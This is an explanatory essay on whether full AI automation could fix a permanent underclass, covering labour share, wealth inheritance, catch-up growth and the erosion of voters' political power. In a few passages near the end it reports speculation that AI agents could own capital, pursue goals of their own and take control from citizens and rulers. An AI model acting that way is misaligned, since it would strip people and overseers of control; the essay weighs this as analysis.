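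The extreme scenario requires investment to stay profitable however much capital already exists. Investors want perhaps 3 percent a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the value their machines lose. The rapid progress that lets machines replace workers adds to that loss by making last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI processors lose 30 percent of their value a year. An investor would then need a return of about 33 percent a year, and Albrecht stresses that investment would have to earn this at every level of capital, forever.

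The hardware part of this objection is weaker than it looks. AI chips lose value quickly largely because newer chips do more for the same money. If an equally capable chip sells for $70 a year after someone paid $100 for theirs, the first owner has lost $30, but new buyers get the same machine labour for 30 percent less. Obsolescence therefore hurts the owners of old chips but doesn't make it harder to expand the total supply of machine labour.

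Albrecht is more convincing when he says that a shortage of land or energy could lower returns. That would keep the capital share below 100 percent. But it would do little for workers, because the income would go to whoever owned the land and energy.

He also overstates the case when he claims that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it, since a worker who can do what a machine does is still worth what the machine would cost. His middle scenario deserves more attention than it gets. If the labour share fell from 60 to 30 percent while output grew tenfold, the average wage would be five times as high. Society would be much more unequal, but employers would still need people, and most people could still sell their labour.

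A different objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce ten reports or ten translations in an hour, and a person can produce one report or two translations. The person is worse at both but gives up less by translating, so there is always translation work to do. But the work may pay very little. If machine time costs 50 cents an hour, a translation sells for 5 cents and the person earns 10 cents an hour. As Barnett says, the principle is compatible with wages too low to buy food. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is enormous, it produces everything itself and sets the prices, which the small partner has to accept.

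A better reason for optimism is that people may go on paying for some work because a person does it. Restrepo doubts that this would matter much, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical AI because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, enough computing power can make up for any such deficit. That is plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for a football match, where the audience pays to see human players.

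Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as that of priests and judges. They find that wages could keep growing even when full automation is technically possible, if there are enough of these jobs. The size of the effect depends on how people spend their money. If people always spent 10 percent of their income on human work, the labour share could never fall below 10 percent. Even at that share, the average wage would be more than three times today's if output were 20 times its present level.

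An average could hide large differences between workers, however. The best performers can serve a worldwide audience, and when Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill in their model, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most workers lose. Demand for human work would also come largely from the machines' owners, leaving many people dependent on the tastes of the rich.

### The labour market in 2025 and 2026

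The American labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest recorded level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share could be below half for 2026 as a whole, which would make it the only such year since 1929.

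AI can have caused little of the fall in labour's share of national income so far. The share held between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Barr said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows it mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so most of the decline happened before generative AI existed. The recent productivity gains also predate AI, Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). Economists disagree about how much of the long decline reflects weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times'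 *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

Data on young workers are a better place to look for an early effect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the Stanford payroll study, used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. The 16 percent fall it found in employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is relative, measured after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it. Employers mostly adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less.

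Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used American household survey data from June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase.

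Both findings could be right. A young person who can't get a programming job may take a different one, which reduces employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. Similarly, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. It also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms that used AI intensively was about the same as at other firms.

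### What economists forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, slightly faster than most official forecasts. Economists who expected little change pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

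The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI matches a highly competent chief executive at running businesses and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They finished answering before most of the AI progress of 2026, so that figure may be too low. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year. Labour force participation, the proportion of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. AI would cause about half of the drop, or some 10 million lost jobs.

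These numbers are hard to reconcile with the technology in the scenario. If robots can do nearly all physical work and AI can manage companies, Korinek and Suh's model predicts growth several times as fast and a collapse in wages. The economists may expect adoption to take decades, or they may doubt that AI could do everything the scenario describes. They were also very uncertain, with 80 percent ranges for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. But participation doesn't measure pay, so a full-time worker whose wage doesn't cover the rent counts the same as a surgeon.

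## Whether wealth positions would become fixed

Even if nearly all income went to the owners of capital, a fixed class would appear only if some people owned far more capital than others and the same families kept it.

The Stone Center (2025), an inequality research center at the City University of New York, gives an example in which a rising capital share does not change relative incomes. Three people earn 150, 60 and 3, and each gets two-thirds of their income from work and one-third from capital. If capital income doubles, they earn 200, 80 and 4. The richest still earns 50 times as much as the poorest, because all three started with the same share of their income from capital.

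### Who owns the capital

Wealth is distributed more unequally than income in the US. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient at 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If the other three quarters held shares in a single fund that owned all the world's capital, the income Gini would climb towards 0.75 as wages disappeared.

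In practice it would probably climb higher, because the kinds of capital that would gain most from automation are also the most unequally owned. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans held 54 percent of the public shares owned by households, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. These figures imply a Gini of at least about 0.9 for share ownership. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. About 60 percent of American households have negligible income from capital, according to Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an essay on the ruling class in the age of AI. In 2021 the figure was 79 percent in Spain and 96 percent in Peru.

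Many people's main asset is a house. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost uniquely badly suited to a leap in automation, because it does not help produce chips, robots or energy and the very rich will not compete to buy it. Little of its value is in the land. The price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. People pay mostly for the building, which wears out, and for being near other people, which they expect to matter less. A homeowner without a wage would still have somewhere to live, which is worth a good deal, but the house would not provide a growing income.

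### How the gaps would widen

Trammell and Patel think that if everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate after full automation, the income Gini would settle at a level such as 0.95. But saving rates and returns differ, so the gaps could keep growing.

If two families each own $1 million and earn 20 percent a year on it, but one saves 90 percent of that income and the other saves 60 percent, their fortunes grow by 18 and 12 percent a year.

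| | Saves 90% | Saves 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Wealth after 50 years | $3.9 billion | $289 million |

The thriftier family ends up almost 14 times as rich as the other. Rich families have tended to save more than poor ones, but the gap would widen no matter which families saved more. Under full automation, heavy saving would no longer limit the gap by lowering returns on capital and raising wages.

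Saving more could also let a poorer family overtake a richer one. If the family saving 90 percent had started with only a tenth of the other's wealth, it would have passed it after about 45 years. Differences in saving can therefore change the ranking among people who own something, but they do little for people who start with nothing, and high returns make their position worse. At a 20 percent return, someone who started with no capital and saved $10,000 every year would never quite catch up with a person who started with $50,000 and left it invested. At a 5 percent return, the same saver would eventually overtake anyone who started with less than $200,000 and left it invested.

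Rich investors may also earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel give private companies as another reason. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly while they are still private, so most of the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

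The usual explanation for this shift is that more of a company's value now lies in things like unpublished technology. Outsiders can't easily judge what that technology is worth, and publishing the details would reduce its value. Small savers can't afford the kind of investigation that large investors can pay for. Extreme inequality could strengthen the trend, because if a few people owned nearly everything, companies would have little reason to bear the cost of a stock-market listing to reach "everyone else's nickels".

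The rise from 8 to 19 percent measures where capital is held rather than its returns, and many private investments fail. Small savers also have some indirect access to private companies, since public companies own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. AI might make it cheaper to value secretive firms or to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept this but doubt that large investors' advantage would disappear entirely. Even a small advantage would add up over time. If two people reinvest everything, one earning 22 percent a year and the other 20, the ratio of their wealth doubles in about 42 years.

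Attitudes to risk matter too. The Kelly rule sets how much to stake on risky investments to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which means growing fast while avoiding ruin. Under simplified conditions, including equal saving rates and equal opportunities, people who invest roughly this way almost certainly end up owning nearly everything, given enough time. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who isn't already among the richest to take unusually large risks instead. They expect most who try this to go bust, but see no other hope of catching up. If they are right, people could still move up, but largely by luck.

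### The routes from work to wealth

Most young people today start out by working and save part of their wages for retirement. The capital they build up makes the next generation's work more productive and better paid. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this cycle. A child's eventual wealth would then depend on how much the parents own per child and what fraction they pass on. Longer lives could delay inheritances so much that people would spend most of their lives far poorer than in their last few decades.

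Families have often lost fortunes because an heir spent them. If no one could earn a new fortune, neither that heir nor the heir's children could recover. Parents who foresaw this would have a strong reason to limit what their heirs could spend, for example with trusts that pay an income but restrict access to the capital. Most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older device for keeping estates within a family, one to two centuries ago. AI agents might make such arrangements stricter, because it may be easier to commit an AI to a fixed policy than to commit a human trustee to one.

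People also become rich through exceptional talent, which is currently hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it by a wide margin. Outstanding people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about a project than about pay. But anyone able to pay for the computing could run copies of a talented AI. An investment fund might then launch hundreds of AI-run companies without needing any human founders.

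This would remove one of the main ways new people displace old money. Founders and early employees currently take a large share of the gains from new firms, so the biggest investors of the past don't collect all of them. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". The argument requires AI to be better than people at both deciding what a company should do and doing it. Until then, founders who use AI may do very well.

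High salaries are a more common route. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović 2026) uses the word "homoploutia" for being rich in both pay and capital. About 3 percent of Americans are in the top tenth for labour income, capital income and total income at once. *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic 2023), which combines survey and administrative data, found that 10 percent of the top tenth of capital earners were also in the top tenth for labour income in 1950. The figure is now 30 percent, and the increase accounts for a fifth of the rise in income inequality between Americans since 1986.

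These families are protected against most bad luck, because their salaries support them through a bad year in the markets and their investments support them if they lose a job. Milanović and Gilman think this arrangement will end one way or another. Their figures suggest that people who now look equally safe could then have quite unequal incomes. Members of this class receive about $20,500 a year each from capital, or about $82,000 for a family of four, while the top 1 percent of capital earners receive almost $100,000 each. Without their salaries, many successful doctors and lawyers would still have a comfortable income by today's standards, but their children would have no way to earn what their parents had earned.

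AI could make pay more equal even while wealth positions become fixed. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), uses household data to model AI's effects. In the model, AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing highly paid workers, but those workers are also better placed to benefit from higher returns on capital. Milanovic's more speculative essay, *El nuevo mundo distópico-utópico de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), imagines a society of four classes, from a destitute lumpenproletariat up to "techno-lords", in which the middle class has disappeared.

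Narrower kinds of automation may already be making it harder for workers to advance. Brookings (2026), from the Washington think tank, argues that robots reduce workers' chances of moving into better-paid jobs, even when they stay employed. Unemployment figures wouldn't show this effect, because the affected workers still have jobs.

### What happened to family fortunes in the past

Milanović and Gilman note that the class of people rich in both pay and capital grew as mobility between generations fell. Wodtke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Class Mobility in the Era of Rising Inequality*, find a more mixed pattern. Among Americans born between 1945 and 1990, overall movement between classes stayed about the same, but people born into the upper and lower classes became less likely to leave them, while people from the middle classes moved more. The falling mobility at the top and bottom,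 which AI did not cause, is the trend that raises concern about a permanent underclass.

Over much longer periods, family advantages have faded but not entirely disappeared. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared the people of Florence in 1427 with taxpayers in the city in 2011. They could not trace family trees across almost six centuries, so they used surnames. A 1427 tax survey recorded each household's assets and the occupation of its head, which they used to estimate earnings. They then tested whether the earnings and assets of people with each surname in 1427 predicted the earnings and property of people with the same surname in 2011.

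A 10 percent difference in ancestors' earnings was associated with a difference of about 0.4 percent in the earnings of their presumed descendants. Taxpayers whose ancestors had been at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 percent more than those whose ancestors had been at the 10th. The corresponding difference in real-estate wealth was 12 percent. The study also found a "glass floor" that kept descendants of the upper class from falling far, and families that had remained over-represented in the elite occupations it examined, which were law, banking, medicine and pharmacy, and goldsmithing.

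The links are imperfect because unrelated families can share a surname. Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare surnames, which if anything raised the estimate slightly. They also shuffled surnames at random among the descendants, which confirmed that the real surnames carried information.

A 5 percent difference is notable after six centuries, or about 20 generations. If half of an advantage survived each generation, only about a millionth would be left after 20. For 4 percent to survive, each generation would have to keep about 85 percent of the previous one's advantage. Barone and Mocetti think this much lasted partly because mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now. Even so, nearly all of the original advantage had gone. Florence is evidence that privilege can last for a very long time, but not that a ruling class stays in place permanently.

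Families have also recovered after losing most of what they owned. The economists Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied white Southern families whose slave wealth disappeared with abolition after the American Civil War. Within two generations, their descendants had largely caught up with the descendants of families that were equally rich before the war but owned fewer slaves. Marriage and connections with other elite families seem to have helped. China's revolution took the old elite's property, but Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that the elite's grandchildren again earn more than their peers. Their families had kept their skills, values and ties with relatives.

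Full automation would weaken several of these channels. Trammell and Patel expect knowledge, culture and genes to matter less and less for how well children do. A family could no longer pass on a place in a well-paid profession, so an elite that lost its property might not recover as the Chinese one did. Connections might matter for longer, because marrying someone who owned capital would still help. But outsiders would also lose the chance to rise through skill. Families would mostly pass on property, which an heir can inherit intact but a new law can quickly take away. The old studies are therefore a poor guide to how long a family's position would last.

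### Countries that would fall behind

Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Trammell and Patel attribute this to poor countries' large supply of badly used labour, which imported machines and know-how quickly made more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. A country that started with a twentieth of the United States' capital per person would still have about a twentieth of its income per person, however fast both grew.

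Foreign investors could still build robot factories in poor countries, but the investors would keep the profits unless the host country taxed them. Natural resources would help a few places, such as the oil-rich Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres. They would not help most poor countries much, because resources earn little of the world's income and foreigners own a large part of them, including about half of South Africa's. Leigh (2026) adds in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that cheap machine expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines, whose growth has relied on selling services abroad.

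In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Leicht thinks the people most worried about joining an underclass are among the best protected. Employees of American AI companies own shares in them and live under a government that could tax or expropriate the industry. Leicht counts 193 other countries that have no frontier AI developer to tax and could lose access to the best systems. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no foreign firms or governments. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start.

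Leicht expects middle powers, meaning rich countries without frontier AI, to make their position worse by shutting out American AI systems. Without the best tools, their firms would also need protection from foreign competitors, so the barriers would have to cover more and more of the economy. Japan and South Korea were able to reopen after a period of protection because they had been growing faster than the rest of the world. Ageing countries with slow growth would instead fall further behind each year. Their citizens would still live well by today's standards, but the goods they sell, such as Milanese suits and Japanese machines, would buy a shrinking share of what the world produced.

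A constant delay in access isn't enough to produce this result. In an economy growing by 20 percent a year, a country that always got new technology two months late would be only about 3 percent behind. Leicht's argument holds only if the delay lengthens or the leaders use each head start to gain something lasting. That could happen in finance or cyber conflict, where AI systems compete directly and the second-best system may lose. It is less likely in a hospital, where last year's model still works. The end of catch-up growth is a more serious threat to most countries, because it would happen even if everyone had the same AI.

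### What could keep positions open

For people who own something, a small share of a vast economy may be plenty. The less thrifty of the two families above still became 289 times richer, and at the same growth rate $10,000 in an index fund would become $2.9 million. People with such savings might never catch up with the richest, who could outbid them for land, but it would be odd to call them an underclass. This growth would not help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth.

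Heirs would still lose some fortunes through reckless spending and bad bets, as they often have and as many people expect, and this could continue for centuries. But their money would mostly pass to other owners of capital, so the richest families could change every generation without anyone poor becoming rich. Dividing an estate among several children would also make little difference at high rates of growth. At 18 percent a year, a fortune grows about 143-fold in 30 years, so each of four children would inherit far more than their parents had started with.

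Today's owners of capital might not stay on top. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper commented under Trammell and Patel's essay that fast technological change creates new forms of capital, which no index fund can fully track. AI systems would know more about these than human investors would, so capital might end up belonging to AIs. This is a good objection to the idea that the descendants of today's billionaires will own the galaxy, but it gives other people no reason to expect a larger share.

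A more hopeful possibility is that AI makes it easier for people who aren't already rich to become rich. In the post *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, the software writer swyx agrees that gaps will widen but argues that AI increases class mobility, because tiny teams can now do very well. Leigh reports evidence that AI helps people who start behind. An AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among the less experienced and less skilled. In a randomised experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

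These gains could make the next few years unusually good for ambitious people without much money. But they come from AI that makes people more productive. If a novice with an AI is as good as a veteran, employers have less reason to pay for experience, and if the AI can do the work without the novice, the gain goes to the AI's owner. Leigh therefore expects capital to benefit most, particularly if a few companies own the leading models and can charge the rest of the economy to use them.

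The most direct way to prevent a fixed class would be to give everyone some capital before wages disappear. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, suggests giving each citizen shares in the top AI companies that they could not resell. The ban on selling matters because, without wages, a person who sold their shares to pay a debt might never be able to buy any again. Patient families would still pull ahead, but people at the bottom would have an income that grew with the economy, and if they could save part of it, they could buy more capital.

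## Whether people would lose their political weight

If most people had neither wages nor capital, their votes would be their main remaining source of power, and they could use them to win back much of what they had lost. Many who fear a permanent underclass think people would lose that power too. Their argument has three steps.

1. Rulers share power with ordinary people and pay for their schools, hospitals and courts largely because they need their work, their taxes and their service as soldiers.
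2. AI and robots remove that need.
3. Rulers who no longer need people gradually stop paying for them and stop giving them a say.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than others at raising ordinary people's living standards. A government pays for schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If its revenue comes from oil or minerals instead, better schools don't increase it. Income from AI would put governments in the same position, and companies would no longer have to offer high salaries to attract staff. The curse could be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and still takes workers to extract. In an earlier version, Drago expected the outcome to become permanent one to five years after AI that outperforms people at most work becomes widely available.

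In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) draws a similar worry from the history of democracy. Democracy has been the exception for most of history, and many of today's democracies are less than a generation old. Von Knebel argues that it spread because it suited elites who depended on mass armies and educated workers, and machines could replace both. Full automation would also give the rich more to fear from elections, because the gap between them and everyone else would be wider and heirs could not claim to have earned the robots they inherited. Voters might also worry less about scaring off managers and investors if the machines kept working whoever owned them.

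### The bargain behind the vote

These arguments draw on a theory of why rich people let poor people vote, even though poor voters tend to want higher taxes on the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain it as a bargain the rich made under threat of revolution.

In their model, a rich elite sets taxes, and the poor majority can seize the country's wealth in a revolution that destroys part of it. Revolution is possible only in some years, for instance after a slump or a lost war. In those years the elite would rather hand over some money than lose everything. But everyone knows the elite will have no reason to keep paying in quieter years. The poor therefore reject a promise of payments and revolt, unless the elite gives them the vote, which lets them tax the rich in quiet years too.

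Suppose a poor person earns 1 a year, would have 1.75 if taxes on the rich were as high as the economy could bear, and would have 1.5 after a revolution. If revolution is possible in one year out of ten, an elite that stays in charge will pay only in those years, which brings the poor person's long-run average to 1.075. The poor person would do better by revolting, and better still with the vote, which brings 1.75 every year. But if revolution is possible in nine years out of ten, the payments raise the average to 1.675, which is more than a revolution would bring, so the elite can keep the vote to itself.

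People therefore get money when the threat of revolution is constant, and the vote when it is temporary. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while an oligarchy kept real power. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote.

If automated security forces made revolution impossible, an elite in this model would offer people neither money nor votes. That would be very bad for people living under dictatorships. The implications for existing democracies are less clear, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that no one can take the vote away once it has been granted. They know that coups happen, and their own historical account includes one in France, which introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and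 had a coup in 1851. They assume this because they think excluding people becomes difficult once they have the vote and have formed parties. But much of that difficulty comes from the resistance that excluded people can put up, and it would decrease if they could no longer strike or fight.

### Did fear win the vote in Britain?

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is the best-studied test of this theory. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the months before Parliament took up his bill, farm labourers rioted across much of the English countryside, partly over threshing machines that took away their winter work.

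In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the election of 1830, before the riots peaked, with the election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Each extra riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier support, local patronage and the local economy. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no clear difference. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in 1830, so the riots probably weren't just concentrated in places that already favoured reform.

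By this estimate, the riots raised the reformers' average share from 42.9 to 48.1 percent. The share actually rose to 56.6 percent, so the riots account for a little under two-fifths of the increase, although the paper says "about half". Its alternative methods gave estimates two to five times as large. One used each constituency's travel distance from the Kent village where the riots began. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the larger estimates come from ignoring how much the effect varied from place to place. He concludes that the evidence doesn't show that the riots got the bill passed, or that fear of revolution drove voters to the reformers.

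Aidt and Franck, the original researchers, have also moved some way from the fear explanation. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, they studied the vote of March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 to 301. Violence in towns seems to have swayed some members of Parliament, but rural violence did not, and petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more than fear of violence. The Act did not give the rioting labourers the vote. It increased the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, and most of the new voters had property.

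Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution regularly led to democratic reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. Von Knebel, reviewing the wider literature, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause and gives more weight to war. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars, when governments needed men to fight and taxpayers to cover the cost. This explanation would still leave democracy vulnerable to automation, because robot armies would not need human soldiers.

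Fear and need don't explain votes for women as well. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite probably contributed to extending the vote, especially to women. If ideas about fairness helped give half the adult population the vote, they may also help people keep it.

### What oil has done to politics

In some oil states, rulers already have an income that barely depends on most people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross used data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth made governments less democratic. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending weakened demands for a say in government, oil money paid for larger security forces, and fewer people moved into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make them push for democracy.

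But comparisons between countries can mislead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo, which are often compared in this debate, differ in too many other ways. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using records going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and some of their tests pointed towards more democracy. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the oil money, but governments nationalised the industry and began collecting the money themselves.

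If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect on politics depends on who collects the income. Most AI companies are private, so a government that relied on taxing them would have to worry about what they wanted. The companies might gain much of the leverage that workers and ordinary taxpayers now have. This danger differs from that of a ruler who controls an oil field, and it could arise even if elections continued as normal.

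Dictators with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the dangers rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, and generous welfare was a way to keep people from joining it. The Omani case shows that people can do well without being economically useful to their ruler. But it is not very reassuring, because the ruler's fear of revolt protected them, and automated policing could remove that fear.

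Norway gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is among the richest and best-governed countries in the world. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years and had honest officials, reliable courts and a press that watched where the money went. This seems to be a general pattern. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not.

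Alaska also held elections before it had much oil money. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put part of the oil revenue into a permanent fund, which has paid residents an equal yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend gives every voter a direct reason to defend the fund, but the governor still cut the payment by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. The next governor won office after promising bigger payments.

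Norway and Alaska are good evidence that voters can keep control of a huge oil income that they did little to produce. But Norwegians and Alaskans also have jobs, pay taxes and could halt the economy by refusing to work. No oil democracy has yet governed a population whose work nobody needed.

### Voters who do not work

Pensioners are the obvious counterexample to the idea that political power depends on work, because governments fear their votes even though few employers need their labor.

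*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a theory of political survival that helps explain pensioners' influence. The theory assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in power and spend money on whoever can keep them there. A dictator with $1 million to spend and 100 essential supporters can give each of them $10,000. A leader who needs half a million voters could give each of them only $2, so it makes more sense to spend the money on something everyone can use, such as a clean water supply. This reasoning does not depend on the voters having jobs.

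The pessimists can reply that pensioners' political power depends on workers. Workers support generous pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the same workers would resist a government that cancelled elections. If nobody worked, pensioners and everyone else would have to rely on the vote alone. That is a fair reply, but the pessimists would then have to show not only that people had become useless to the economy, but also how a government could stop counting people's votes or make them count for little.

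Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that laws and norms outlast the interests that produced them. Judges, officials and voters don't reconsider every year whether democracy still serves their interests. Britain's hereditary lords, for example, kept their seats in Parliament for generations after industry had overtaken land as the main source of wealth. But the elected chamber took away their veto over most laws in 1911, and most of them lost their seats in 1999.

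If ordinary voters followed the same course, they would lose influence over decades. Drago's one to five years therefore looks too short for countries with well-established courts and parties, at least if everyone keeps to the rules. But the lords' decline is also a warning, because they lost out to people who had become more important than they were. Competition between countries could speed up voters' loss of influence. A state that spent heavily on its citizens might fall behind a rival that spent the same money on chips and weapons, although the cost would be easier to bear in an economy many times richer than today's.

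### When police and soldiers are machines

An election result counts only if the people with weapons respect it. So far, anyone who wanted to overturn one has needed the help of many soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom could refuse. Dictators face the same problem. In Petrograd in early 1917, troops ordered to put down demonstrations joined them instead, and the tsar fell within days.

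Machines would not change sides out of sympathy with a crowd. A small staff could direct them, and AI could read messages and track movements on a scale that once required a huge secret police. Von Knebel expects cheaper repression and automated armies to help autocrats in particular. For people in democracies, losing this check on government may be more serious than losing their wages. A jobless majority could still vote a government out, but could do little if the government refused to leave and its forces obeyed it.

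Goldstein and Salib agree that elites would have no special reason to share their wealth if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but they doubt that it would fall that far. Technology that helps a government watch its citizens might also make it easier for citizens to threaten the government. Trammell and Patel also suggest that political power may rest partly on people's ability to disrupt things, which they could keep after their work had lost its value.

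The ability to cause disruption is a weak substitute for being needed. When workers strike, the easiest way to get production going again is often to give them some of what they want. People who can only cause damage give the government a reason to make concessions, but also a reason to watch them more closely and lock up the organisers. If disruption became easy enough to frighten a heavily armed state, it would also frighten most voters, who might welcome the surveillance.

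Goldstein and Salib also argue that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with rulers. Poor AI agents, for example, might want taxes and transfers, as poor people do. This seems to offer human citizens little comfort, because AI agents that pursued their own goals could take control from citizens as well as rulers, while obedient ones would not restrain a ruler.

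A lot would depend on whose orders automated forces followed. Soldiers sometimes obey illegal orders out of fear or loyalty. A country could in principle build automated forces that refused such orders, or that acted only with the approval of several independent authorities. These might protect an election better than human troops do. But the people in charge would have to accept that design before they were tempted to misuse the forces, and outsiders would need a way to check that nobody had changed it.

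### Noticing in time

If every party came to depend on the same few companies, elections could stop making much difference, and voters might find this harder to notice than a cancelled election. Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to stop their loss of influence because losses in one area weaken their defences in another. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

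One sign that would be easy to track is the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 percent in the average OECD country in 2022. If it rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, governments would be relying much less on taxing their people's work. That would be a good reason to look more closely at who influenced government decisions, though it would not prove that democracy was failing, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy.

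AI could also make politicians easier to watch. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. It also describes the possibility of the state using AI to watch citizens, which resembles Orwell's *1984*.

Wages might mislead workers about their bargaining power, because in some of Korinek and Suh's examples wages collapse only late in automation. Workers could therefore feel prosperous and secure for most of the time they still had leverage, and begin to organise when a strike would no longer hurt anyone.

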